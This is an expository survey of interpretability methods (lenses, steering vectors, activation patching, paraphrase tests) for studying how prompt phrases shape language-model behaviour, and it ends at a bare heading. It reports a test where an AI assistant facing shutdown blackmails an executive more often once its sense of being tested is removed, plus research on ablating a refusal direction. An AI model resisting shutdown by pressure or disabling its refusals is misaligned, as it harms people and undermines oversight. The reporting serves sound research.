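A token's initial embedding is the same in every text, before any layer has taken the context into account. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) asked whether these embeddings store word meanings or are only placeholders, with the meaning added in later layers. The placeholder option corresponds to meaning eliminativism, the view in philosophy of language that people can produce and understand utterances without a fixed stock of word meanings.

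They took all 50,265 embeddings from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model similar to BERT, and used a standard algorithm to group nearby vectors into 200 clusters. They then read through the clusters, set aside 74, mostly symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 whose members were clearly related in meaning. One has "smell", "scent" and "aroma" near its centre, another has "split", "divided" and "separated", and others contain countries, body parts or words of praise. A second study compared the clusters with people's ratings of words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. The researchers describe the findings of both studies as very positive.

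This is good evidence against the placeholder view, at least for RoBERTa. It is weaker evidence for anything like a dictionary, because the researchers named the themes after seeing the clusters, and some of the themes are loose. One, labelled "colours and flavours", includes "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Beer". The distributional hypothesis also predicts clusters like these. Grindrod and Grindrod note that a cluster of politicians' names may reflect facts about the world more than the meaning of the names.

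A word split into several tokens has no embedding of its own, so the model has to build a representation of it. In *From Tokens to Words* (2025), Guy Kaplan and colleagues found that this happens mainly in the early and middle layers, at the word's last token, and that it works even for odd splits such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". When they fed the resulting activation back in as an input embedding, the model treated it as the whole word, although it had never received such an input in training. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that some parts of the attention mechanism copy whole words, while separate parts copy single tokens. When they disabled the single-token parts, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

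There is less evidence for whole phrases. In 2020, Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger found that phrase representations in the models of that time depended heavily on which words the phrase contained, with little sign of anything else. Current models are far more capable, but a test of a phrase-level probe still needs to rule out that the probe is only detecting individual words. For example, a probe for "in one sentence" should distinguish that phrase from "use one egg, and put a full stop at the end of each sentence", which contains "one" and "sentence" but doesn't ask for a single sentence.

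### Reading activations as words

A probe finds only the property that its designer chose. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labelled examples. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The products are the tokens' logits. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

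logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a word in the same direction as the final layer. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the final layer uses the first for "one" and the second for "many". If an earlier layer stores them the other way round and later layers swap them, the activation (0, 2) in that earlier layer will make the model output "one", but the logit lens will show "many". According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found the logit lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

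Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, used the same translation step to score the words of a prompt, a method they call Token Distribution Dynamics. In one example, they ask why the model continues "Tracy praises those lucky" with "guys" and not "guy". The forward version takes the next-token distribution after each word, subtracts the probability of "guy" from that of "guys", and credits the word with the change in this difference since the previous word. If the difference is 0.01 after "praises" and 0.06 after "those", then "those" scores 0.05. This takes one run, because the model computes a distribution at every position anyway. The backward version starts with only the last word of the prompt and adds the earlier ones one at a time, and a third version adds the two scores.

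The scores use only the final layer, so in practice the method compares outputs. The forward version adds the words from first to last, and the backward version adds them from last to first. If an empty prompt counts as zero, the average of the two scores covers two of the word orders that a Shapley value averages over. A two-word prompt has only these two orders, so the average equals the Shapley value.

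### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) replace the logit lens's assumption with a measurement. They work at Anthropic and mostly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If software changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, the final-layer activations change at that position and all later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix of the rates of change, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The researchers computed Jacobians on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining, and averaged them over prompts, over starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

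J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one matrix per layer, which then serves for every prompt:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In the example with "one" and "many", J_ℓ would swap the two numbers, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0), so the lens would correctly output "one". The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

Each token also has a J-lens vector, its row in the product W_U J_ℓ. This vector is the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the activation, averaged over contexts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small change to the activation in this direction raises the token's logit fastest on average.

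Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the activation. For a model with 3,584-number activations, 1,000 prompts require about 3.6 million passes, though software can batch them and researchers only have to compute the matrices once per model. Fewer prompts may be enough. The lens beat the logit lens with just 10 prompts in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern across layers as 1,000.

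### Why the lens averages over contexts

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with the word. Suppose a small push along one direction of the activation changes three logits as follows, with invented numbers:

| Context | "sentence" | "phrase" | "S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into French, where a sentence is "une phrase" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
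| A question about first letters | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| An ordinary conversation about grammar | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.30** | **0.27** |

In two of the three contexts, the push mainly raises some other token, because the task converts "sentence" into something else, but the average still ranks "sentence" first. Averaging over 1,000 varied prompts would shrink the task-specific effects much further, while the steady effect on "sentence" would remain. The lens therefore estimates what an activation makes the model more likely to say across many contexts, now or later, which may differ from what the model is about to say in the current context.

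The tests fit this description. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token in most layers, but better at finding intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. This was true for all six kinds of prompt the researchers tried. A third method, the tuned lens, which uses maps trained to match the model's final output, tended to jump ahead to the answer.

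The Jacobian lens gives useful readings in the layers between roughly the first third and the last few. Before that range it produces mostly noise, and after it the lens shows the next token instead.

### Swapping and removing words

Like a probe, the readout could pick up information that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by editing activations along the J-lens vectors. To swap two words, they calculate how much of each word's vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant".

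Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the top answer to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

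Swaps succeeded less often when the same one was reused for many purposes. Pairs such as "France" and "China" were exchanged in prompts whose answer was a capital, a language, a continent and so on. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Failures were most common where the original word was only weakly present in the readout. Numbers swapped poorly, for instance, perhaps because the model's working representation of a small number doesn't match the vector for the number's token.

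In another test, they built an activation vector for each of many concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a part made of up to 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe trained on the whole activation could therefore be highly accurate while relying mostly on information that hardly affects what the model reports.

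A word's appearance in the readout also doesn't show that it affects the model's output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked which language the passage was in, or to name a famous author in that language, where the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

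The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on the prompts with an unstated step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

More selective removals also changed behaviour. In one test scenario, an AI assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which had appeared in the readouts. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

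Making a model say a word by adding that word's J-lens vector proves little, because each vector is constructed to be the direction that promotes its word. The swaps that change a later step of reasoning are harder to explain this way, and these results most need independent replication on models other than Claude.

### What the average leaves out

The average is also the method's main weakness. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. If a direction raises a word's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero. They show that the weight the lens gives to a direction is the product of three quantities:

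weight = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. Lag coherence, from 0 to 1, measures how constant the effect is from one later token to the next, and context coherence measures how similar it is from text to text. A direction with magnitude 4 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.2 has a weight of 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A direction with magnitude 1 and both coherences at 0.9 has a weight of 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about twice as much, although its average effect is a quarter of the size.

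The lens therefore detects lasting matters, such as the topic of a document, better than anything that changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues give "today is opposite day" as an example of a rule that changes how a model has to process everything else. Such a phrase could transform a reply but barely show up in the lens, because its effect on each word depends on the context. They confirmed their predictions only on an artificial task with two-layer models, so it is still unclear how much the readout misses in a real language model.

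In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead interpret the lens as a linear predictor of the model's average future final-layer activation. The average Jacobian would be the best such predictor if activations followed a multidimensional bell curve. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from a bell curve, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan, Ding and colleagues allow for this, and in Qwen3-8B they find that the error from both curvature and non-bell-shaped data is largest in the early layers, where the readouts are noisy. They also find that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. They report that the lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably when they keep only the top 10 to 20% of positions, but describe the work as still in progress.

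The lens's most serious limit for studying phrases is that it has one vector per token. "Prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens are also limited to tokens. A readout is also an unordered list, so "one sentence about two pancakes" and "two sentences about one pancake" could produce much the same entries. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to derive similar vectors for words and phrases of several tokens, but suspect that these methods can be improved. Even a good vector for "in one sentence" would represent the disposition to say that phrase, whereas the phrase's functional meaning in the recipe request is to make the model stop.

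### Effects that the reply does not reveal

The lens can still detect effects that a comparison of replies would miss. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it replied only with the count. But in the readouts, "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" ranked near the top until the final layers, alongside "halfway" and "done", which track the count. This shows that words related to introspection were active, but not that the model introspected. Showing that "and introspect deeply" made those words active would require a second run without the phrase.

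Other experiments in the same paper include that comparison. The researchers asked models to copy an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When the researchers told models to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

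Whether the model is told to concentrate on a concept or ignore it explains only part of this. The concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when it was told nothing. In some variants, mentioning the concept activated it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Much of the effect of "concentrate on citrus fruits" may therefore come from mentioning citrus fruits.

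The same instruction can also have different internal effects in two models that write identical text. Gurnee and colleagues told a finished assistant and its untuned base version not to think about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time, and the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in both models' readouts. But words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the assistant and 17% with the base version, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the assistant registers its failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction itself.

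A phrase can have an effect even when the readout is empty. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information both times, but the information was in a form the lens could read only when the model was asked about it.

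## Adding and subtracting a phrase's effect inside the model

A phrase such as "in one sentence" can change the activations at every later position in the prompt and the reply. Researchers can measure that change by running the model with and without the phrase and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. They can then add the difference to the activations in a run that lacks the phrase and see whether the reply gets shorter. Unlike a Jacobian-lens swap, this method doesn't depend on translating activations into words.

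### Computing a difference vector

Take N requests, x₁ to x_N, and let x_i⁺ be request x_i with the phrase added. If h(x) is the activation at one layer and the last position of the prompt, the difference vector is

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i)]

Here is an invented example with two requests and activations of two numbers:

| Request | With the phrase | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
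| Pancake recipe | (3, 6) | (1, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Omelette recipe | (6, 3) | (2, 0) | (4, 3) |
| **Average** | (4.5, 4.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | **(3, 4)** |

Averaging over many requests keeps what the phrase changes in all of them, while anything specific to pancakes or omelettes tends to cancel out.

The simplest way to use the vector is to add a multiple of it to the activations of another run, which researchers call steering:

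h′ = h + αv

A strength α of 1 adds the phrase's average effect, 2 adds twice as much, and −1 pushes the activation the opposite way. A more careful version controls how much of the direction the activation ends up with. Let u be v scaled to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8), so that h · u is the amount of this direction in h. To set that amount to a target z, compute

h′ = h + (z − h · u) u

In the example, z averages 6.3 with the phrase and 1.3 without it. A researcher sets z to 6.3 to imitate the phrase in a new request. The natural choice for removing the phrase's effect from a run that contains it is to set z to 1.3. Amnesic probing sets z to 0, which in this example is below the average without the phrase.

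### Instructions as vectors

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) computed such vectors for instructions about format, length and particular words in four small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without any instruction, replies met the format requirements about 10% of the time. Adding the matching vector raised this to about 30%, while putting the instruction in the prompt gave 60 to 90%.

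The length experiment is close to the pancake case. The researchers computed a vector from instructions such as "The answer should be brief", then added it while Phi-3 Mini wrote a film plot. Without steering, the plot had 15 sentences and 324 words. At a strength of 20 it had 3 sentences, and at 40 it had one sentence of 23 words. Increasing the strength therefore shortened the plot, but no strength specifies "one sentence" the way a written phrase does. Anyone who wants a one-sentence plot from the vector has to find a strength that happens to produce it.

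Adding a vector for an instruction not to use a given word made the model more likely to write that word. When the researchers translated these vectors into tokens with the logit lens's final step, the forbidden word ranked near the top. Much of what the vectors captured was apparently the mention of the word, as with the citrus fruits that models were told to ignore. The researchers got the intended effect by computing a vector for *including* the word and subtracting it.

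### Sufficient and necessary

If adding the vector to runs without the phrase produces the behaviour, the vector is sufficient for it, at that layer and strength and for requests like those tested. The direction is necessary if removing it from runs with the phrase eliminates the behaviour. When a phrase works through two separate routes, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, a vector for one route is sufficient but not necessary, because the other route still produces the behaviour after that vector's direction is removed.

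In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting its activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

An earlier experiment bears on the relation between vectors and prompts. In contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the two versions of each text differ only in the last letter. Both contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the answer that shows its opposite. The researchers averaged the differences at that letter, then added or subtracted the result while the model answered 50 new questions. They also wrote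 system prompts that asked for each behaviour. The scores are the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt, vector added | Prompt, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
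| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Flattering the user | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

For the first two behaviours, subtracting the vector cancelled the prompt's effect almost exactly. For immediate rewards, the subtraction lowered the score by 0.33 with the prompt but by only 0.05 without it, which suggests that the prompt acts partly along the vector's direction. In the third row, though, the vector worked and the prompt didn't, so the vector for a behaviour can differ from the vector of a phrase that asks for it. The flattery vector barely changed the multiple-choice answers but did change free-form replies.

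### Opposed prompts

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the method to prompts again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of a trait to start. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe how the procedure generates five instructions that bring out the trait, five that bring out its opposite, and 20 questions to combine them with. The persona vector is the average activation under the first kind of instruction minus the average under the second. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

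With opposed prompts, no run lacks an instruction altogether. If A⁺, A⁻ and A⁰ are the average activations with the first instruction, with its opposite and with no instruction, then

A⁺ − A⁻ = (A⁺ − A⁰) + (A⁰ − A⁻)

The first bracket is the effect of the phrase under study, and the second is the reversed effect of a different phrase. Anything the two instructions share, such as their length or the mention of a word, cancels out, so contrasting "include the word" with "avoid the word" would probably have prevented the problem with forbidden words. But a persona vector for "evil" also partly reflects the effect of an instruction to be kind, so it doesn't measure the effect of the "evil" instruction alone.

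### Steering compared with plain prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several kinds of steering with asking for the concept in the prompt. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had 72 texts that featured it and 72 that didn't. A language model then gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the user's request, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

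Prompting scored 0.89 on average and the difference vector 0.24. The best steering method, which learned its vector by training, scored 0.54. Stronger steering consistently made replies less relevant to the request. Directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many separate features, scored 0.17. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that these directions could come close to the 0.62 of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, if researchers used labelled data to choose the features.

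The same difference vectors detected concepts very well. When given a random text with the concept and a random text without it, the vector scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, slightly better than a language model asked to judge. A direction can therefore track a concept very well and still be a poor way to produce it, which is a version of the usual objection to probes.

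*AxBench* computed its difference vectors from texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, not from prompts asking for such texts, so its results don't establish how well a vector can replace a phrase. A direct test has to derive the vector from the prompt's effect on the activations.

### How much of the prompt's effect the vector reproduces

Heyman and Vandeputte carried out that test. They had a model write a reply with an instruction in the prompt, then fed the same reply back in without the instruction. Subtracting the activations gives the instruction's effect at every token of the reply:

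Δ_i = h_i(with the instruction) − h_i(without it)

Δ_i was large at some tokens and very small at others, so a single constant vector does not capture the phrase's effect. This fits the earlier finding that a few positions account for most of a change in output.

The researchers then steered three models towards being evil, flattering the user or making things up, and had a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. Strong steering makes text incoherent, so they compared the methods at the strength that gave the same coherence as prompting:

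| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| The same, with a strength for each token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| The same, with a strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

In the last two rows, a small formula calculates the strength at each token from the activation there. The ordinary difference vector reproduced less than half of the prompt's score in every model. The full version, which is no longer a single vector, matched or exceeded the prompt's score.

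A high score could still come from a different internal change, so the researchers also measured the relative error:

‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 0 means that steering changed the activations exactly as the prompt did, and 1 is the error without steering. The error between two differently worded instructions for the same trait is a good baseline. For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, steering at all layers gave a lower error than this baseline from layer 10 onwards. Steering at one layer pushed the error above 1 at that layer, so the activations there were less like the prompted ones than they were without steering. The error fell below 1 in later layers.

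Format instructions were harder to imitate. With difference vectors computed by Stolfo and colleagues' method, four models complied 20 to 39% of the time, compared with 62 to 86% for the written instruction. The best trained version reached 61 to 72%, but the researchers had trained it to produce the right replies, not to match the activations. For several instructions, training to match the activations made almost no progress, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't represent what those instructions do. Five of the 12 types also include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, and one vector can't represent every possible number.

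*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment of the same kind. It used 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, each with a suffix that a search procedure had optimised to produce a target behaviour. Applying each suffix's difference vector to its own prompt reproduced the behaviour in 50% of cases, or 63% at double strength. The average of all 30 vectors worked better, reproducing it in 67% of cases, or 80% at double strength. Evidently, some of what a phrase changes in a particular prompt is noise unrelated to the behaviour.

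All these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. In these models, at least, a difference vector is evidence about part of an instruction's effect, and *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) makes the same point about vectors extracted from worked examples. A vector that produces the right behaviour may still not do everything the original text did.

### Different vectors with the same effect

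Suppose the later layers use only the first of an activation's two numbers. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of equivalence for five traits in two models, and concluded that successful steering alone is not enough to show that a vector represents a particular concept.

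The choice of prompts also changes the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors from the same data with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors' average effects were similar, but the cosine between pairs of vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Between 29 and 43% of test cases also moved in the wrong direction, which the averages do not show.

There may be more agreement than the cosines suggest. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors for refusal and found that different methods worked through interchangeable parts of the model when applied at the same layer. They could set 85 to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect, and some of the numbers that mattered were the same across methods. Freezing all the attention proportions reduced the effect by only about 9%.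 The vectors mainly changed what information attention passed along, and hardly changed which tokens it came from. A written phrase can't work entirely this way, because it has no effect unless the rest of the text attends to it.

The effect of adding or subtracting a vector also depends on the layer and the strength used. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when they added it at nearby layers, but its effect dropped steeply from about layer 17. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a phrase has no such vector.

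Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects in three models and found a statistically significant effect for 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours. Steering Gemma-3-4B to show more initiative changed 36 other behaviours. Random directions had almost no effect, so the side effects weren't just damage from interfering with the model. A written instruction to show initiative might have some of the same side effects, but a researcher would have to measure them to find out.

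General ability can also suffer. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, subtracting the vector for making things up lowered the model's score on two-option knowledge questions from 0.63 to 0.57. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Checking a few benchmarks may not be enough, because *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a steering strength chosen to protect one set of abilities could still harm others.

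### Copying activations to find where the effect is

A difference vector is an average, and researchers usually choose where to add it by trial and error. Activation patching instead copies the actual activations from one run into another, one place at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

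*PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to shift it. Repeating the third step for every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer.

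Patching was also the first step in building function vectors, an early example of a task compressed into a vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied prompts that show a task through examples, such as words followed by their opposites. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads, the units that each carry out their own attention step, pass on what the task is. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to images, writes out the calculation. Let ā_j be the average output of head j at the last token over many prompts for the task. The head's causal effect is

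P(correct answer | uninformative examples, head j set to ā_j) − P(correct answer | uninformative examples)

The function vector is the sum of ā_j over the heads with the largest effects (10 heads in GPT-J, a 2021 model). Adding it to a new run can make the model perform the task without examples.

However, a function vector is not a general representation of the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the attention heads that cause the behaviour with those that represent a concept the same way in open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found almost no overlap between the top 20 of each. The heads that make the model produce an opposite therefore seem to be largely separate from those that represent "opposite" consistently across formats, and what the second group represents is arguably closer to semantic content.

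Patching a phrase's effect into a run without the phrase requires a token position to receive it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used a filler token for this in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. One run contained an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective, while the other contained only the filler and the adjective. The researchers copied the activation at the instruction's last token, a punctuation mark, into the filler's position. They scored the result by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so an answer that rises from tenth to second place goes from 0.1 to 0.5. They preferred this to the answer's logit because a large activation can raise the logits of all tokens.

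Copying the activation often moved the correct answer up the ranking, so the model had condensed much of the instruction into the final punctuation mark before processing the adjective. But copying two layers together usually helped more than the combined gains from copying each alone. The "both needed" pattern from the removal experiments therefore also occurs between layers. Someone who patches one layer at a time could conclude that neither layer matters, and a difference vector added at one layer could fail for the same reason.

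A linear probe distinguished the instructions with over 98% accuracy, both in the finished models and in the versions without instruction tuning. Information can therefore be easy to read from an activation even if it doesn't affect the output in a simple, additive way. The experiment used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and instructions that came before the text they applied to. The results may not apply to "in one sentence", which often comes at the end of a request.

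*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about which parts of a model matter could depend on how researchers measured success and how they constructed the run without the relevant information. Some ways of constructing that run seemed to give the model input unlike anything it normally receives, so patching involves the same choice of baseline as deleting the phrase from the prompt.

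## Experiments that replace the phrase

Difference vectors and patching show how a phrase's effect passes through a model, but not whether the effect depends on what the phrase means. "In one sentence" might shorten a recipe because the model treats it as a request for a single sentence, or because the word "sentence" near the end of a request tends to come before short text. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing the phrase with other words and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

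If the effect tracks semantic content, a paraphrase should preserve it, a change of meaning should alter it to match, and nonsense should destroy it:

| Replacement for "in one sentence" | Kind of change | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|
| "in a single sentence" | Paraphrase | Still one sentence |
| "in ten sentences" | Change of meaning | Ten sentences |
| "ni eon tencesen" | Nonsense | As long as with no phrase at all |

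As with removal, a difference between the replies to two paraphrases counts against the first prediction only if it is larger than the difference between two sets of replies to the same wording.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, states the strictest form of the first prediction, that a language model with a perfect model of the world would behave identically when given logically equivalent phrasings. It also tests a change of meaning that should switch the answer, asking for the smaller of two things instead of the larger.

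### Paraphrases

Early results went against the first prediction. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that performance could change greatly when only a prompt's formatting changed, such as its spacing and punctuation, which hardly affect what it means to a reader. Rewording had similar effects. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes tests of five models on 120 tasks, with 26 paraphrases of each prompt that differed from the original in specific linguistic ways. Some tasks were more sensitive than others, and the same kind of rewording could affect models differently. A researcher therefore can't assume that any one kind of paraphrase will be equivalent to the original for every model.

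More recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measures how often models put the subject first in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat, where the subject is the dog. The researchers kept a paraphrase of a prompt only if two judges agreed that it had the same meaning, preserved the constraints of the task, was natural English and changed the wording substantially. Across 262 prompts and four models, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable shift in this rate. This is good evidence that the overall rate doesn't depend on the exact wording, but shifts in individual prompts could have cancelled each other out.

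*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the novelty of models' outputs, produced less stable results. It compared the original prompt with five rewordings and checked whether each pair of wordings ranked the models in the same order. Few pairs met its criterion for agreement. However, it generated only ten replies per model for each rewording, and it acknowledges that chance may have contributed to this result.

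A model can reply consistently to each of two wordings and still give different results between them. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected 20 genes from measurements of gene activity, and the researchers compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of genes two lists share divided by the number of distinct genes across both. Two closely related prompts each gave highly stable lists when repeated, but the lists differed between the prompts.

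The researchers note that those two prompts differed slightly in emphasis. Nearly all paraphrase experiments have this problem because few paraphrases are exact, so a model that responds differently to two of them may be responding to a real difference in meaning. The strict judging in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reduces the problem, but it could also remove the rewordings most likely to shift the model's response.

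### Rewording an instruction to an agent

An agent is a language model that chooses its own actions, such as opening and writing files. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of public-service records and system prompts as open as "Do what you want." In a pilot published in November 2026, they reworded each of two such prompts in two ways and ran two small models in four scenarios, ten times per combination.

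The largest change occurred in the education scenario. Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one rewording and 100% with the other. The two rewordings were "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do".

Ten runs per wording is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If both rewordings had the same true rate, the probability of a split of 0 out of 10 against 10 out of 10 would be at most about 1 in 524,000. However, this is one of many comparisons in the pilot, and Kozachek and Srivastava identified the statements by matching patterns in the notes the agent wrote at each turn. A rewording could therefore have changed how the model phrased its notes as well as how often it sought an instruction.

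Other results show why the original prompt should be repeated, because its rate can differ as much between two sets of runs as it does between wordings. In the governance scenario, Llama-3.1-8B produced a file or chose itself a task in 53% of runs with "Do what you want" and in 80% and 100% of runs with the two rewordings. When the researchers later ran the original prompt again with the same 15 random seeds, the rate was also 100%.

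The kind of work each model did varied much less than these rates. In all 16 combinations of rewording and scenario, any files Llama left at the end of a run were boilerplate that contained nothing from the records and never contradicted them. Qwen wrote no boilerplate, and its files agreed with the records. A paraphrase can therefore preserve one aspect of a prompt's effect and change another, so whether the effect survives rewording depends on which measure of behaviour the researcher chooses.

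### Larger and newer models

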